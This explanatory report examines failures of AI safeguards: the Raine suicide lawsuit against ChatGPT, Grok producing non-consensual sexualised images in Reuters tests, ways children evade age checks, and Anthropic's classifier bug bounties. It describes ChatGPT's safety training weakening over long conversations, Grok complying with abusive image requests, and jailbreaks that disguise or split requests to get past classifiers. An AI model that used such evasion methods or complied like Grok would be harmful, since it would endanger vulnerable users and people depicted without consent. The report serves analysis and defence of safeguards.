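The probability should rise more slowly than in the table because real messages aren't independent. Ten bleak messages from a novelist finishing a chapter provide little more evidence than the first one did. A monitor should also track the number of flagged messages per week rather than their share of all messages. According to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. At that rate, 20 flagged messages a week would be less than half a percent of the traffic,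 and a monitor that tracked the share might find nothing unusual. The weekly number had grown about eightfold since December, so a monitor that tracked it would have been much more likely to detect the change.

Monitoring whole conversations requires a company to analyse a long record of intimate messages, which some users will reasonably dislike. It also produces many false alarms. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would affect about 900,000 people, so the first response to a flag has to be fairly mild, such as refusing to discuss methods of self-harm rather than calling the police.

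### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Unlike the software that scores single messages, the model that writes ChatGPT's replies takes earlier parts of the conversation into account, but its safeguards can weaken in a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the family sued, acknowledges that the safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should prevent.

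This is the most useful evidence in the case, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness. It also matches the general pattern the family describes. But OpenAI was not admitting anything about Adam's conversations, and it did not publish how quickly or how often the safeguards weaken.

The weakness makes it harder to separate evasion from ordinary use. Someone who wanted to get past a refusal could deliberately prolong a conversation, but lonely or distressed people also talk for hours and may weaken the safeguard without knowing it exists. Tests that use only single questions would miss both cases. In February 2026, ten months after Adam's death, OpenAI said it was working on tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

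### OpenAI's answer and the terms of use

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company pointed out that Adam had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it the people he reached out to ignored him.

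The more than 100 referrals show that the safeguard was often active, but they are weaker evidence that it worked. The repetition was a sign that the referrals weren't having any effect, as with Autopilot's 150 or so prompts to the driver in Texas. The referrals also don't contradict the family's main allegation that ChatGPT gave harmful answers as well as helpful ones.

In its answer, OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, which it further described as unauthorised, unintended or "unforeseeable", according to TechSpot. OpenAI cited its rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm and its provision against relying on the output as the only source of facts. Its terms also forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI denies blame for teen’s suicide, claims he broke terms* (2025).

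Terms like these give a company legitimate grounds to close the account of someone who attacks its safeguards, and a court may consider a user's breach when it divides the blame. But they do almost nothing to protect a suicidal 16-year-old. A rule against seeking advice on self-harm applies to the same people the safeguard is supposed to protect, and few of them will have read it. The clause on bypassing safeguards is more relevant to the story about a character, but it is a much weaker argument if ChatGPT had proposed that story.

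The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to act, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen’s misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The family had by then amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard before Adam's death. If the evidence supports that allegation, the misuse argument is even weaker, because Adam could hardly have bypassed a safeguard that OpenAI had already removed.

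Outsiders can't yet judge whose reading of the chats is right. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected passages that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. According to a December update, the family chose to keep only part of them sealed, so more of the record may become public.

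### Where the case stands

On 3 February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate Raine with other ChatGPT lawsuits in California (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. Swift reported that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

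Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and in some of the complaints they also point out that its guardrails are easy to circumvent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states hold OpenAI responsible for how easy circumvention is, although the company blames the users who do it.

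These cases leave open whether a chatbot counts as a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) discusses two cases in which courts avoided a general answer and asked whether particular features, such as warnings, defaults and safeguards, resemble things that product law already covers. Causation is also an open question. Even if a jury finds ChatGPT's answers indefensible, it may still have to decide whether Adam would have died without them. OpenAI says he had also found information elsewhere.

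### What OpenAI changed

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents if their teenager appears to be in distress. It also began sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a person whom OpenAI may notify of a self-harm concern (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Both software and trained reviewers help detect these concerns, which should reduce false alarms.

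The trusted contact is optional, and someone hiding suicidal thoughts from everyone they know may be the least likely to name one. Tesla's recall had a similar weakness, since its optional mode probably appealed most to careful drivers. The parental controls work only for families that use them, and they also depend on OpenAI knowing that a user is a teenager.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes an update to ChatGPT's default model that reaches all users and was made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced the replies that fell short of what OpenAI wanted by 65% to 80%, which is a large improvement but leaves 20% to 35% of them.

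In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", a later change meant to address patterns that develop over time. These notes carry earlier warning signs forward so the model can use them when it replies. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so there was little sign that the extra caution made ordinary conversations worse.

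If the share of safe replies to self-harm cases rose by 39%, it can't have been above 72% before, because the new share can't exceed 100%. This suggests that ChatGPT still had plenty of room for improvement more than a year after Adam's death. But OpenAI presumably chose difficult cases, so ChatGPT wasn't necessarily failing more than a quarter of its distressed users.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary could affect later replies. A novelist wrongly recorded as suicidal might have trouble getting help with a chapter, but it would be worse for the software to record someone in danger as a novelist.

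OpenAI ran all of these tests itself and judged the replies by its own standard. Good replies are also a proxy for what matters, less harm to people. OpenAI hasn't published evidence on whether the replies reduce harm, and it would be difficult to collect because the company rarely learns what happens after a user closes the app.

### Grok and photographs of real people

Users needed far less ingenuity in the Grok case. In summer 2025, xAI gave Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that people used Grok to undress women in photographs around the turn of the year. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that Grok produced thousands of these images on X, Musk's social network, without the subjects' consent, as well as sexualised images of people who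 appeared to be minors.

xAI restricted the feature in two steps. By 9 January 2026, Grok was telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, though the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures for free (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes both). Charging for the tool probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace. But it did nothing to check whether the person in a photograph had agreed to the edit.

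In a second step, on 14 January, X announced measures to stop people from creating images of real people in bikinis and other revealing clothing. A photograph doesn't show whether its subject consented to the edit, so a rule about clothing is a sensible substitute for one about consent, even though it also prevents a swimwear model from editing her own pictures. However, WIRED and outside researchers found that xAI's standalone app and website could still produce "undress"-style images, so a user who met a refusal on X could go there instead.

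Desmarais also reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of the Grok content it analysed in mid-January. This is evidence of what people were using Grok for, but it doesn't measure how well the new limits worked, because the limits weren't meant to stop adult images of invented people.

### The Reuters tests

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) is a better test. Nine reporters, six men and three women, uploaded ordinary, clothed photographs of themselves and asked Grok to make them sexualised or humiliating, telling it that the people pictured had not consented. dev.ua's *Despite Musk’s promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned Grok that the person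 was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to humiliate the person.

At that rate, a user who made two independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one image. If the guardrail stopped 99% of attempts, the chance would be about 2%.

The sample was small, and the reporters chose the requests, so 82% isn't an estimate of how often Grok complied with users in general. The published counts also don't show how many requests included each kind of warning, so it's impossible to tell whether the warnings had any effect. The testing began on the day X announced its new limits, and some requests may have come before the changes fully took effect. But Reuters reported on 3 February that Grok still produced such images. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that the limits seemed to make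 some difference to what Grok's public account on X would post, but the reporters ran their tests in private chats.

OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Grok as a system that "bypasses safeguards". This is misleading, because the safeguards were either absent or too weak to need bypassing. The reporters got images even though they volunteered a false, incriminating reason for their requests, which should have led Grok to refuse. They did not disguise their requests or invent a respectable purpose, whereas Adam Raine allegedly got an answer by giving an innocent reason that was false.

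Moving from X to the standalone app is closer to evasion, since the user is avoiding a known limit. But even that requires no deception, and xAI could have closed the gap by applying the same rule to every product. Until it did, studying clever jailbreaks for Grok would have done little to protect the people in the photographs.

Regulators in several countries had begun to scrutinise Grok before Reuters published its results, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation. This scrutiny seems to have helped bring about the limits on X. Nine Reuters reporters were able to check the new safeguards using their own photographs, and their results show why a regulator shouldn't accept an announcement of safeguards as proof that they work.

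### Two accounts of responsibility

OpenAI blames misuse by the user, while xAI described "lapses in safeguards" and called the problem "isolated", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Neither account fits well with the concept of foreseeable misuse that NHTSA applied to Autopilot. OpenAI called Adam's use "unforeseeable", but a company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards evidently expects some of them to try. xAI came closer to accepting that its product was at fault, but 45 images from 55 requests don't look like an isolated lapse. It was also easy to predict that people would use an image editor with an adult mode on photographs of women they knew. Foreseeability wouldn't settle the Raine case, because OpenAI could have foreseen the misuse and still be right that ChatGPT did not cause the death.

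## Age checks on AI products

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers work only if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. Adam Raine's family says ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age, but many young users never state theirs, and some lie. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), UK children are more likely than adults to use AI chatbots. AI companies now check users' ages by estimating them from faces, predicting them from behaviour or reading them from identity documents.

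### Faces, habits and documents

Facial age estimation software predicts a person's age in years from a photograph or short video. It has learned from faces of known age, so it measures how old someone looks. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that the method is good at confirming that someone is well above or below an age limit. It makes more errors near the limit, because a face changes little between 15 and 16.

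Age prediction, or age inference, estimates a user's age from how they use their account. It can cover every user without asking them to do anything, and it can revise the estimate with more evidence. But usage habits are only loosely related to age. The system may classify a teacher who spends every evening on homework questions as a pupil, or a teenager who mostly writes code as an adult.

A document check reads the date of birth on a passport or driving licence, so it can determine age to the day. Its weak point is that a child can present someone else's document, such as a parent's licence. Many checks therefore also compare the photograph with a live selfie. A good forgery or an older sibling's document may still pass, and a person with no document can't pass.

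Companies can't compare these methods on a single accuracy figure. A study for the UK's data protection and communications regulators, published by the DRCF, distinguishes methods that estimate an age from those that give a yes-or-no answer. Accuracy is usually measured as the average error in years for estimates and as the share of people wrongly classified for yes-or-no checks.

### Moving the threshold

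Yoti, which sells facial age estimation, reported in 2025 that its software was off by an average of 1.1 years for people aged 13 to 17 and 2.1 years for those aged 18 to 24, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. These figures come from the vendor and aren't specific to AI products, but they show that a stricter age threshold would wrongly turn away more young adults.

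Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age. Its standard deviation σ is then about 1.25 times the average error, or 1.4 years for the teenagers and 2.6 for the young adults. If a chatbot for adults admits anyone whose estimated age is at least t, a person of true age a gets in with probability

1 − Φ((t − a) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

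| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds wrongly admitted | 20-year-olds wrongly stopped | 24-year-olds wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 23% | 22% | 1% |
| 21 | 0.2% | 65% | 13% |
| 25 | Almost none | 97% | 65% |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 21 stops nearly all the 17-year-olds, but it also stops about three times as many 20-year-olds. The table probably understates how many children would pass. On the same assumptions, about 0.14% of people aged 13 to 17 would get an estimate of 21 or more, but in Yoti's tests 0.7% did. Large errors are therefore more common than a bell curve implies.

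Ofcom recommends that services using facial age estimation set a threshold above the legal limit, which it calls a "challenge age" (Wiggin's *Age assurance*). Shops do much the same when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. A 20-year-old who is estimated to be below the threshold then has to complete a second check but doesn't lose access, provided they have a document to show. This makes a strict threshold much easier to justify.

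### Character.AI and other companion chatbots

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit to zero (Çelebi, 2025, *Character.AI is closing the door on under-18 users*).

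To find users under 18, the company built a model that judges age partly from the characters a user chooses to talk to. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company (techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report in The Verge). Choice of character seems an unreliable sign of age, because an adult who likes cartoon heroes may look young, and a teenager who learns how the model works can choose different characters. Mistakes also matter more here than on most services, because a misclassified adult loses the main feature until Persona verifies their age.

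eSafety examined four companion services, Character.AI, Chub AI, Chai and Nomi, and found that none had robust age checks. After it sent them legal notices in October 2025, Character.AI introduced checks for Australian users in early 2026, Nomi promised further ones and Chub AI withdrew from the country. Chai ended free access to its companions. Charging for them may put off some children, but it is a poor age check, since a child can use a parent's card.

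In Australia, companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must now confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to it, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. Since 9 March 2026, ChatGPT and similar services have also had to keep such material from under-18s or face fines of up to A$49.5 million ($35 million) (The Star's *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026)).

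### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. Its article *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals the model uses, including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use over time. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about.

If the model predicts that a user is under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play. An adult can reverse this by giving Persona a live selfie, an identity document or, in Italy, possibly both. Until then ChatGPT still works for most purposes, so a false alarm restricts an adult much less than it does on Character.AI. OpenAI says on its help page that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. At ChatGPT's scale, wrongly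 flagging even 1% of adults would affect millions of people.

The appeal to Persona corrects only the error of classifying an adult as a teenager, because a 15-year-old classified as an adult normally has no reason to appeal. OpenAI also stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, so a child who wrongly passes verification could be treated as an adult until they grow up.

In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom expresses "serious doubts" about some models of this kind and warns that they may have missed large numbers of children. Ofcom assessed social media services, not chatbots. ChatGPT may have better evidence, since people who talk to it for hours tend to mention their teachers or their jobs. Only error rates measured on its own users could show whether that evidence makes it accurate enough.

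### How children get past checks on other services

The most detailed figures on evasion are for social media, dating and pornography services. Some of the methods would also work on AI products, but the rates of evasion may differ.

In July 2025, as new British rules took effect, people passed the face checks on Discord and Reddit by showing the camera a video-game character, according to The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification*. Both services asked users to move to prove they were live people, which the character could do. Reddit's check came from Persona, which also serves OpenAI and Character.AI, so the weakness could also affect chatbots. However, Persona may have fixed it since, and the article gives no evidence that the trick worked on ChatGPT.

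Other methods need even less skill. Ofcom fined AVS, a pornography provider, £1 million after finding that children could too easily get round its photo check by uploading a picture of an adult (Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*).

Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts since 10 December 2025. For eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the change and again about three months after it. The share with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The 357 children who still had one gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

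| Reason for still having an account | Share of the 357 |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round the check | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
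| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

The 12% who used make-up, a borrowed document or a similar trick come to about 43 children, or roughly one in 20 of everyone surveyed. This doesn't show that the checks are hard to beat, because half of those who kept an account had met no check on at least one platform and so had nothing to evade there. eSafety expects evasion figures to depend partly on whether children face a check.

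eSafety also found that a few platforms let children attempt the same check ten or more times, although good practice is no more than five. If a child has a 23% chance of passing each time, like the 17-year-olds at the lowest threshold above, five independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one pass, and twelve give 96%. Real attempts are less independent because the software assesses the same face each time, but a change of lighting or expression may alter the estimate. eSafety wants platforms to require a second, stronger method when they have reason to doubt the first result.

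Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. British figures on how many children get around age checks depend heavily on how researchers collect them. Only 5% of children told Ofcom they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though Ofcom warns that children may under-report this. But usage data show that in December 2025, about one in ten people aged 15 to 17 spent time on dating services that had age checks meant to keep them out.

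The number of daily VPN app users in Britain also doubled for a time, to about 1.5 million, according to the UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online*. That number includes adults, many of whom may have wanted to avoid showing their face or documents.

### Testing a check against false faces

The plastic heads that some Tesla owners put in front of cabin cameras have their counterpart here in photographs, screens and masks. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 calls the use of such an object a presentation attack. To test a system, a laboratory makes several kinds of false face, presents each kind many times, and has real people use the system as well. It then reports two error rates:

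false faces accepted = false faces classified as real / false faces presented

real people rejected = real people classified as false / real people presented

The laboratory calculates the first rate separately for each kind of false face, because an average can obscure a serious weakness. If a system stops all 100 prints and all 100 screens but accepts 60 of 100 masks, its average error is 20%, even though masks succeed 60% of the time. A small test can also make a system look better than it is. If none of 100 masks gets through, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

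ISO/IEC 30107 sets no pass mark, so a vendor's statement that it has tested to the standard means little unless the vendor also reports how often its software accepted false faces, how often it rejected real people, and which false faces were used. A vendor can always accept fewer false faces by rejecting more real people. The standard covers only what someone shows to the camera, not fake video sent directly to the software.

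In 2023 NIST, the US standards institute, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers against nine kinds of false face or disguise. Some algorithms were good at detecting two or three kinds, but none caught all nine. Combining four of the algorithms that best detected impersonation worked better than using any one of them, which suggests that their misses only partly overlapped. The software worked from ordinary images, without a depth sensor or an instruction to move, so some phones should be able to do better, though the people making false faces have also had three years to improve.

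A child can ask an adult to sit in front of the camera for the age check. Even perfect detection of false faces wouldn't catch this, because the adult's face is real and live, and the age estimate may be correct. To detect the switch, a company has to look for signs after the check that someone other than the adult is using the account, which is a good argument for continuing age prediction after verification.

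### Privacy and exclusion

As long as OpenAI predicts a ChatGPT user's age, it also keeps profiling their activity. The user can stop this by verifying their age, if that option is available, but only by giving Persona a selfie or a document. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, never the selfie or document, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. This limits what a thief could steal, but theft is still a risk. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents collected for age-related appeals.

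Checks meant for children also affect adults, because a service can't identify the children without checking everyone else. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes this point about Britain's ban on social media for under-16s, planned for 2027. Ofcom has named four methods it considers reliable at that age: photo ID, digital identity services, bank checks and facial age estimation. VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) reports that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. They are old enough to use the services but may struggle to prove it, and Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* says those without valid photo ID will probably have to take action.

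Bank checks would help many of them, since about 90% of people that age have an account. James Baker of the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, objects that Ofcom left out age signals from companies such as Apple and Google, which could confirm an age range without making people give each service more data (Baker, 2026). eSafety already encourages platforms to use Apple's signal alongside other checks. The signal would also suit chatbots, but it is only as reliable as the age recorded on the device, which may not be the user's age when a family shares the device.

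Facial age estimation requires no documents, but it is less accurate for some people than for others. When NIST tested six age estimators in 2024, error rates were almost always higher for female faces. A good appeals process would limit the harm to people the software misjudges. Ofcom found that some services offered no appeal and a few only let users repeat the check they had just failed. Only six services could tell Ofcom how many appeals had succeeded.

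## Classifiers that screen for weapons requests

Even a perfect age check can't show what an adult plans to do with a chatbot's answer, so AI companies examine the conversation itself to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed measurements of the classifiers it uses for this, including how long people spent attacking them and how many harmless requests the classifiers blocked. The evidence on the plastic heads that fool some Tesla cameras is mostly drivers' accounts, with no comparable measurements.

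### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original method, which starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. The chemical-weapons rules allow Claude to explain high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because without it a classifier tends to block too much.

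A language model that was not trained to refuse then writes requests that fall under each rule, along with answers to them. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests and trains the classifiers on all of it. If a new threat appears, the company can change a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

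The first version used two classifiers. One screens the user's request before Claude answers. The other screens the answer as Claude produces it, one token (roughly a word) at a time. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If p_k is its estimate after k tokens and τ is the threshold, the system cuts the answer off at the first k for which

p_k > τ

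By the time the classifier flags an answer, the user may have read everything written so far, so the classifier has to recognise harmful answers early. It learns to do this from the beginnings of answers, each labelled by whether the full answer was harmful.

### The bug bounty

Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 of them took an active part over two months, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on what participants reported. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

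None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is far too much for a commercial chatbot. The bounty therefore mainly showed that a universal jailbreak is hard to find when the classifiers are extremely strict. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, but a real attacker could still have used the extra tokens, which is a good reason to test the finished product as well as the classifier.

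Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of prompts from the bounty to measure what each layer contributed. The prompts got harmful answers 16% of the time from a model without safety training and 14% of the time from one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of what got past the input classifier. The rates were low even without classifiers because many participants had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, hoping to score points from an automated grader.

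The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In a deliberately simple model based on their most successful participant, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. The chance of getting one for all N steps is then

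0.6^N

For ten steps, that is about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. This is reasonable for a novice, who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. But a trained chemist who gets eight of the ten answers may be able to work out the other two, so Willison's objection is strongest for attackers who already know a lot.

### What a usable version costs

Anthropic then trained a less strict version that covered only chemical weapons, permitted a longer list of topics, and ran on a smaller, cheaper model. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the research, the company tested this version on 10,000 software-generated jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time when Claude had only its refusal training, and 4.4% of the time when the classifiers were added. Some used methods that were absent from the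 classifiers' training, but the prompts were fixed, so the test didn't cover a person who changes approach after a refusal.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. They also raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 more refusals, too few to rule out chance, so the true increase could have been noticeably higher or lower.

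At this scale, even a small refusal rate can mean many refused requests. The table shows how many harmless requests each version would refuse per million, assuming nearly all the traffic Anthropic measured was harmless.

| Version | Refusal rate | Wrong refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bug-bounty prototype, all four weapon types | 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved 2025 method, all four weapon types | 1.74% | 17,400 |
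| Improved 2025 method, chemical weapons only | 0.38% (increase) | 3,800 |
| 2026 successor, all four weapon types | 0.05% | 500 |

The 0.38% refusal figure people usually quote for the 2025 classifiers covers only one kind of weapon. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to all four kinds, the classifiers refused more than four times as much.

An average over all users also hides that wrong refusals fall mostly on people who ask about science. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. If one request in 50 were about chemistry and all the wrong refusals fell on those, an overall rate of 0.38% would mean refusing 19% of harmless chemistry requests. An overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 2.5% of them, which might still irritate a chemistry teacher.

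As with checks for false faces in cars, most flags would probably be mistakes even at the lowest false-positive rate, because real attempts to build weapons are rare. Suppose that ten requests in a million are real attempts and a classifier catches nine of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would also block about 500 harmless requests, so roughly 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. A single flag is therefore enough reason to withhold an answer, but a poor reason to close someone's account.

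### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Two days in, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

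Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The other two entrants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

It is hard to say how much effort this took. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 participants who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. In total, 13,960 users tried the challenge and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The smaller group is the better comparison, since many of the others were probably just curious. Participants took a week to break a system much like the one that had stopped more than 95% of the automated attacks.

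Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while somebody trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate users who kept triggering them and patch the weakness they found. Both points are fair, but the second depends on Anthropic noticing the attack, and a state weapons programme could spend far more than $20,000 on finding an attack.

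### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed a weakness in having one classifier read the request and another read the answer. An attacker could spread a request through harmless-looking material, or have Claude answer in disguised terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. These tricks also made Claude less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one such attack and to 32% with another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken Claude less.

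Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious flaws in it less than half as often per attempt as in the older pair, but it needed 50% more computation.

They recovered the cost by screening in two stages. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better, more expensive one. The total cost, as a share of what it would cost to run the expensive classifier on everything, is

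cost = c + r

where c is the cost of the cheap classifier relative to the expensive one and r is the share of traffic it passes on. In their first version, c was about a third and r about 10%, so the total was about 43%. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms, because a flag at that stage only leads to a second look.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes internally as it writes, so c is almost zero. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so the total falls to roughly 5.5%, an eighth of the earlier figure. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% extra computing when it guards Claude Opus 4.

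A harmless answer and a harmful one may open with the same sentence. A probe trained to label every token according to the whole answer learns to rate that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training to concentrate on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm and to let it rate a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, which prevents one odd word from blocking an answer.

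For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the scores of the probe and the more compute-intensive classifier with nearly equal weight. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because a probe and a classifier share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do. A car's camera and torque sensor complement each other for the same reason.

Cunningham and colleagues had testers try to get answers to eight forbidden questions past each design. They recorded a high-risk flaw when an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

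| Design | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Traffic refused | Computing relative to the older pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

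In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version that got all eight questions answered. Testers found four for the older pair of classifiers, taking an average of 27 hours to find each one.

The final version certainly uses less computing, but the table is weaker evidence that it is harder to break. If it were as vulnerable as the older pair, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference between the final version and the two designs before it could easily be luck. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during the research.

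Such tests can miss universal jailbreaks. Testers in the paid programme also found none for the two-stage design without the probe, but expert attackers outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

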